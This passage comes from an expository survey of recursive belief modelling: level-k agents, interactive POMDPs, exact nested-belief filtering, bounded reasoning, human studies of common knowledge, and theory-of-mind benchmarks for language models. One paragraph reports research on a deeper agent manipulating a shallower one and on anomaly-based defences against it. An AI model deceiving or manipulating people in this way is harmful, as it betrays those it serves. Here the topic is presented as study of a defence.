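| left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
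| right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

A now gives probability 0.85 to the tiger being on the left, and 0.745 to B thinking that it probably is.

Keeping track of B's beliefs helps A predict what B will do. In a three-round version, A starts with no information about B's beliefs. After one growl from the left and no creak, A assigns a probability of about 0.97 to B listening again. A level-0 agent would assign 0.8 in every round, whatever it had heard.

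The amount of computation grows quickly with the level. To predict B, A must solve B's decision problem, and at level 2 it must also solve the problems nested inside it. If there are M models at each level, an agent at level l has to solve on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, an agent at level 3 has to solve about a thousand POMDPs, and even one can be very hard to solve.

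### Why the agents cannot both be right

Suppose A reasons at level k and correctly takes B to be at level k − 1. B then wrongly takes A to be at level k − 2. If both agents are at level k, both are wrong, because each takes the other to be at level k − 1. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi let an agent consider every level below its own, but the two agents still can't both be right, because each would need the other's level to be lower than its own.

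So although these agents' beliefs are definite, at least one agent's belief about the other is not well-specified. Shah's conclusion is therefore true of agents that rank each other this way. It is not true of Brandenburger's Ann and Bob, with their stacks of coins, because their memory states referred to each other in a loop, which the ranking forbids.

An agent can be wrong about how its partner reasons and still predict what the partner does. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) paired language-model agents with fixed levels from 0 to 2. In each of 15 rounds, both agents chose one of two options, and each got 5 points if their choices differed. Every game began after a round in which their choices matched, and each agent remembered only its partner's last choice. Pairs one level apart always scored the maximum of 75 points,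 and all other pairs scored 0.

The reasoning at each level explains this. Suppose both agents have just chosen "left". A level-0 agent responds to its partner's last choice by switching to "right". A level-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with "left". A level-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. When levels 1 and 2 meet, the level-1 agent wrongly takes its partner for a level-0 agent but still predicts all of its partner's choices correctly.

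Mu and colleagues also built an agent that records how well each level has predicted its partner and relies on the most successful one. It scored at least 70 points with every fixed partner, but two copies of it scored 0 together. Neither copy was one of the three kinds of partner the other considered, and identical agents that start from the same point keep making the same choice. A version that chose between the levels partly at random scored about 68 with a copy of itself.

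How much the levels matter depends on the game. When Mu and colleagues added a third option and made the language model's output more random, two level-0 agents averaged 40.5 points, while a level-1 agent paired with a level-2 agent averaged only 46.5 or 61, depending on which was player 1.

A wrong model is more dangerous when the agents' interests conflict. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, argue that a deeper agent can manipulate a shallower one, which cannot represent what the deeper agent is doing. Two agents with a shared table of worlds can both be right about each other, so their claim that this limitation affects all recursive models is too broad.

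A shallow agent may notice that its opponent's behaviour doesn't fit any of its models. It can then stop relying on them and act defensively, for instance by quitting the game even if that lowers its own payoff. In a repeated ultimatum game and a zero-sum game, this defence reduced exploitation and led to more equal outcomes. A deeper agent can anticipate the defence, but it can avoid triggering it only by behaving roughly as its victim expects.

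### Keeping every level in a finite form

Agents can avoid ranking each other if they know how each of them chooses actions. *Multi-Agent Filtering with Infinitely Nested Beliefs* (Zettlemoyer, Milch and Kaelbling, 2008) shows how such agents can update every order of belief at once. The paper assumes that the agents are cooperating and that each agent's strategy, as a function of its beliefs, is common knowledge.

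Their program stores the possible histories of the world and the possible memories of each agent. For each history, it has the probability of each memory, and for each memory, the probability of each history. It can calculate any order of belief from these numbers when an agent needs it, just as one can from the table of eight worlds. The difficulty is that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. Three shortcuts reduce it without introducing any error:

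- The program drops histories and memories that all the agents know to be impossible.
- It merges memories that lead to the same beliefs. For example, ten growls can form 1,024 sequences of "left" and "right", but only 11 different counts.
- It starts afresh when the agents' beliefs about the current state are the same and this is common knowledge, as when everyone knows that the tiger has just moved.

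If the lists are still too long, the program keeps only the most probable entries, which makes its results approximate.

Zettlemoyer and colleagues tested the program on three problems. In a version of the tiger game, one agent could hear the tiger but not open doors, and the other could open doors but had to wait for the first agent's signal. The program calculated their beliefs exactly in a fraction of a second per step, however long the game lasted. Without the shortcuts, the time per step grew exponentially.

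In the second problem, two robots pushed boxes around a three-by-four grid. The exact method could not get past the fifth step. When the program kept at most 100 entries in each list, it gave good estimates in a reasonable time.

They also tried the muddy children puzzle. With up to ten children, the program took a few seconds per step and the children raised their hands at the right time. When the children's observations of each other's foreheads were only 90% reliable, the program could handle up to five children by dropping unlikely histories. All the muddy children still raised their hands eventually, but on average later than in the original puzzle.

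The exact method gives all the agents well-specified beliefs at every order, which a ranking by levels cannot do. But it requires common knowledge of strategies, which agents that have just met are unlikely to have. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's agents can instead consider several models of a stranger and learn which fits best. The approximate version of the program may also drop the history that actually happened, and the resulting beliefs would then not be well-specified.

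### Ignoring fine distinctions

Kets (2012), in *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty*, limits depth without making either agent underestimate the other. Each agent sorts the other's memory states into groups and has probabilities only for the groups. In a small example, which works equally well with a coin, A and B each have four memory states:

| Memory state | Certain that the coin is | Certain that the other believes it is |
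|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads |
| 2 | heads | tails |
| 3 | tails | heads |
| 4 | tails | tails |

Each agent puts the other's states 1 and 2 in one group and states 3 and 4 in another. When A is in state 1, A is certain that B is in state 1 or 2, and therefore that B believes the coin is heads. But B thinks A believes heads if B is in state 1, and tails if B is in state 2. A assigns no probability to either state separately, so A has first-order and second-order beliefs about the coin but no third-order belief. A doesn't distinguish between states 1 and 2, which is different from thinking they are equally likely.

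Limited depth does not by itself make an agent's beliefs wrong. If the coin is heads and both agents are in state 1, each is certain that the other's state is in a particular group, and each is correct. In interactive POMDPs, the error comes from assuming that the other agent is always shallower.

However, if B acts differently in states 1 and 2, A can't calculate what its own actions are worth. *On Markov Games Played by Bayesian and Boundedly-Rational Players*, by Chandrasekaran, Chen and Doshi, extends Kets's approach to games with many rounds. It requires each agent's strategy to be *comprehensible* to the others, meaning that the strategy is the same in all the states that they group together. Some ordinary equilibria don't meet this requirement, and a game may have no equilibrium that does. Chandrasekaran and colleagues don't find this troubling, since some equilibria are too complicated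 for agents with limited reasoning.

Kets's agents can still have some beliefs of very high order. Suppose A and B are looking each other in the eye. If both believe that they have eye contact, each also believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. All these statements are true in exactly the same states, so an agent that assigns a probability to the simplest one assigns a probability to all of them. Kets proves that an agent of limited depth can have a belief about a high-order event only if that event coincides with one of sufficiently low order.

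Kets also argues that a public announcement of a fact can create common belief even if the agents lack some of the beliefs in the usual infinite list (both believe the fact, both believe that both believe it, and so on). In the example, "both believe that both believe the fact" is true after the announcement, but also in one state without an announcement. The agents group that state with another where the statement is false, so they can't assign the statement a probability. They can still be certain that the announcement was made, which implies the statement.

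This result depends on an odd feature of the model: an agent can believe something without believing a weaker statement that follows from it. Kets acknowledges this and notes that a different definition of belief might remove this feature, but only by relaxing the usual rule for adding probabilities.

### Do people reason level by level?

People might recognise common knowledge by working through who knows what about whom, or simply by noticing that an event is public. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) tested these possibilities in two experiments.

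For the first, they recruited 69 people and excluded 9 who failed comprehension checks. Each participant read three stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. In one story, both saw an event in each other's presence. In another, only one of them knew that the other knew about the event. In the third, each knew that the other knew about it, but neither realized that the other knew this about them. Participants then rated, on a scale up to 100, how certain they were that Edward had various thoughts, from "a car crash just happened" to thoughts with six levels of knowledge about knowledge.

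For the public event, the average rating was 87.7 for the event itself, 76.2 for two levels, 74.1 for four and 72.5 for six. If people had to build these beliefs one level at a time, the ratings would probably fall much more steeply between two levels and six.

The participants also read a sentence with 18 levels, which nobody could be expected to follow, and chose which of three commentators they agreed with. One thought that Edward and Sally had this kind of knowledge no matter how many levels were added, another thought that they did not, and the third had no idea. When the event was public, 63.3% agreed with the first commentator, compared with 23.3% when only one character knew that the other knew.

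The second experiment used cartoons instead of stories, in case the difficulty lay in the language. De Freitas and colleagues recruited 59 people, excluded two, and showed the rest a cartoon of two security guards noticing a coffee spill in a library. When the guards saw the spill and each other, 89.5% of participants accepted the 18-level thought, compared with 17.5% when neither guard knew that the other had seen the spill.

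People therefore seem to rely mainly on whether an event is public, but they make mistakes. In the cartoon where neither guard knew about the other, the average ratings for thoughts about the other's knowledge were between 30 and 36, although nothing in the cartoon justified such thoughts. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake while designing the study, and the third spotted it. The experiments measured only what people think others are justified in believing, not whether they would act on such beliefs.

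### Measuring depth in language models

Public events also complicate tests of artificial agents, because they let a model answer a deeply nested question in one step. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched together when the cake was last moved, the answer is where the cake is. The paper therefore counts how many different events it takes to settle what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on. In Hi-ToM, an older test, only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions need four different events.

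They wrote 1,000 new questions that all require the full number of orders. When four language models answered directly, their average score fell from 73.5% at the first order to 20.0% at the fourth. The best model, GPT-6 Sol, fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. When the models could reason before answering, their average at the fourth order was 60.5%. The questions are hard for people too. In a small pilot, participants who could not reread the stories got 33.3% right overall and about 9% at the fourth and fifth orders.

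Many of the errors seem to come from stopping too early. Two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, often gave the correct answer to a shallower question, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks. Such answers made up 75% of Gemma's wrong answers at the fourth order and 50% of Qwen's.

A method from You and colleagues got better results by dividing the work between a language model and an ordinary program. The model lists the events in a story, who saw each one, and who knew that they had seen it. The program then works out the nested beliefs from this list, much as Zettlemoyer and colleagues' program derives every order of belief from one set of histories. With reasoning switched on, this raised the average score at the fourth order from 60.5% to 83.2%. When the researchers supplied correct lists for a set of 90 questions, the program answered every one correctly, so its earlier mistakes on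 those questions had come from errors in the lists.
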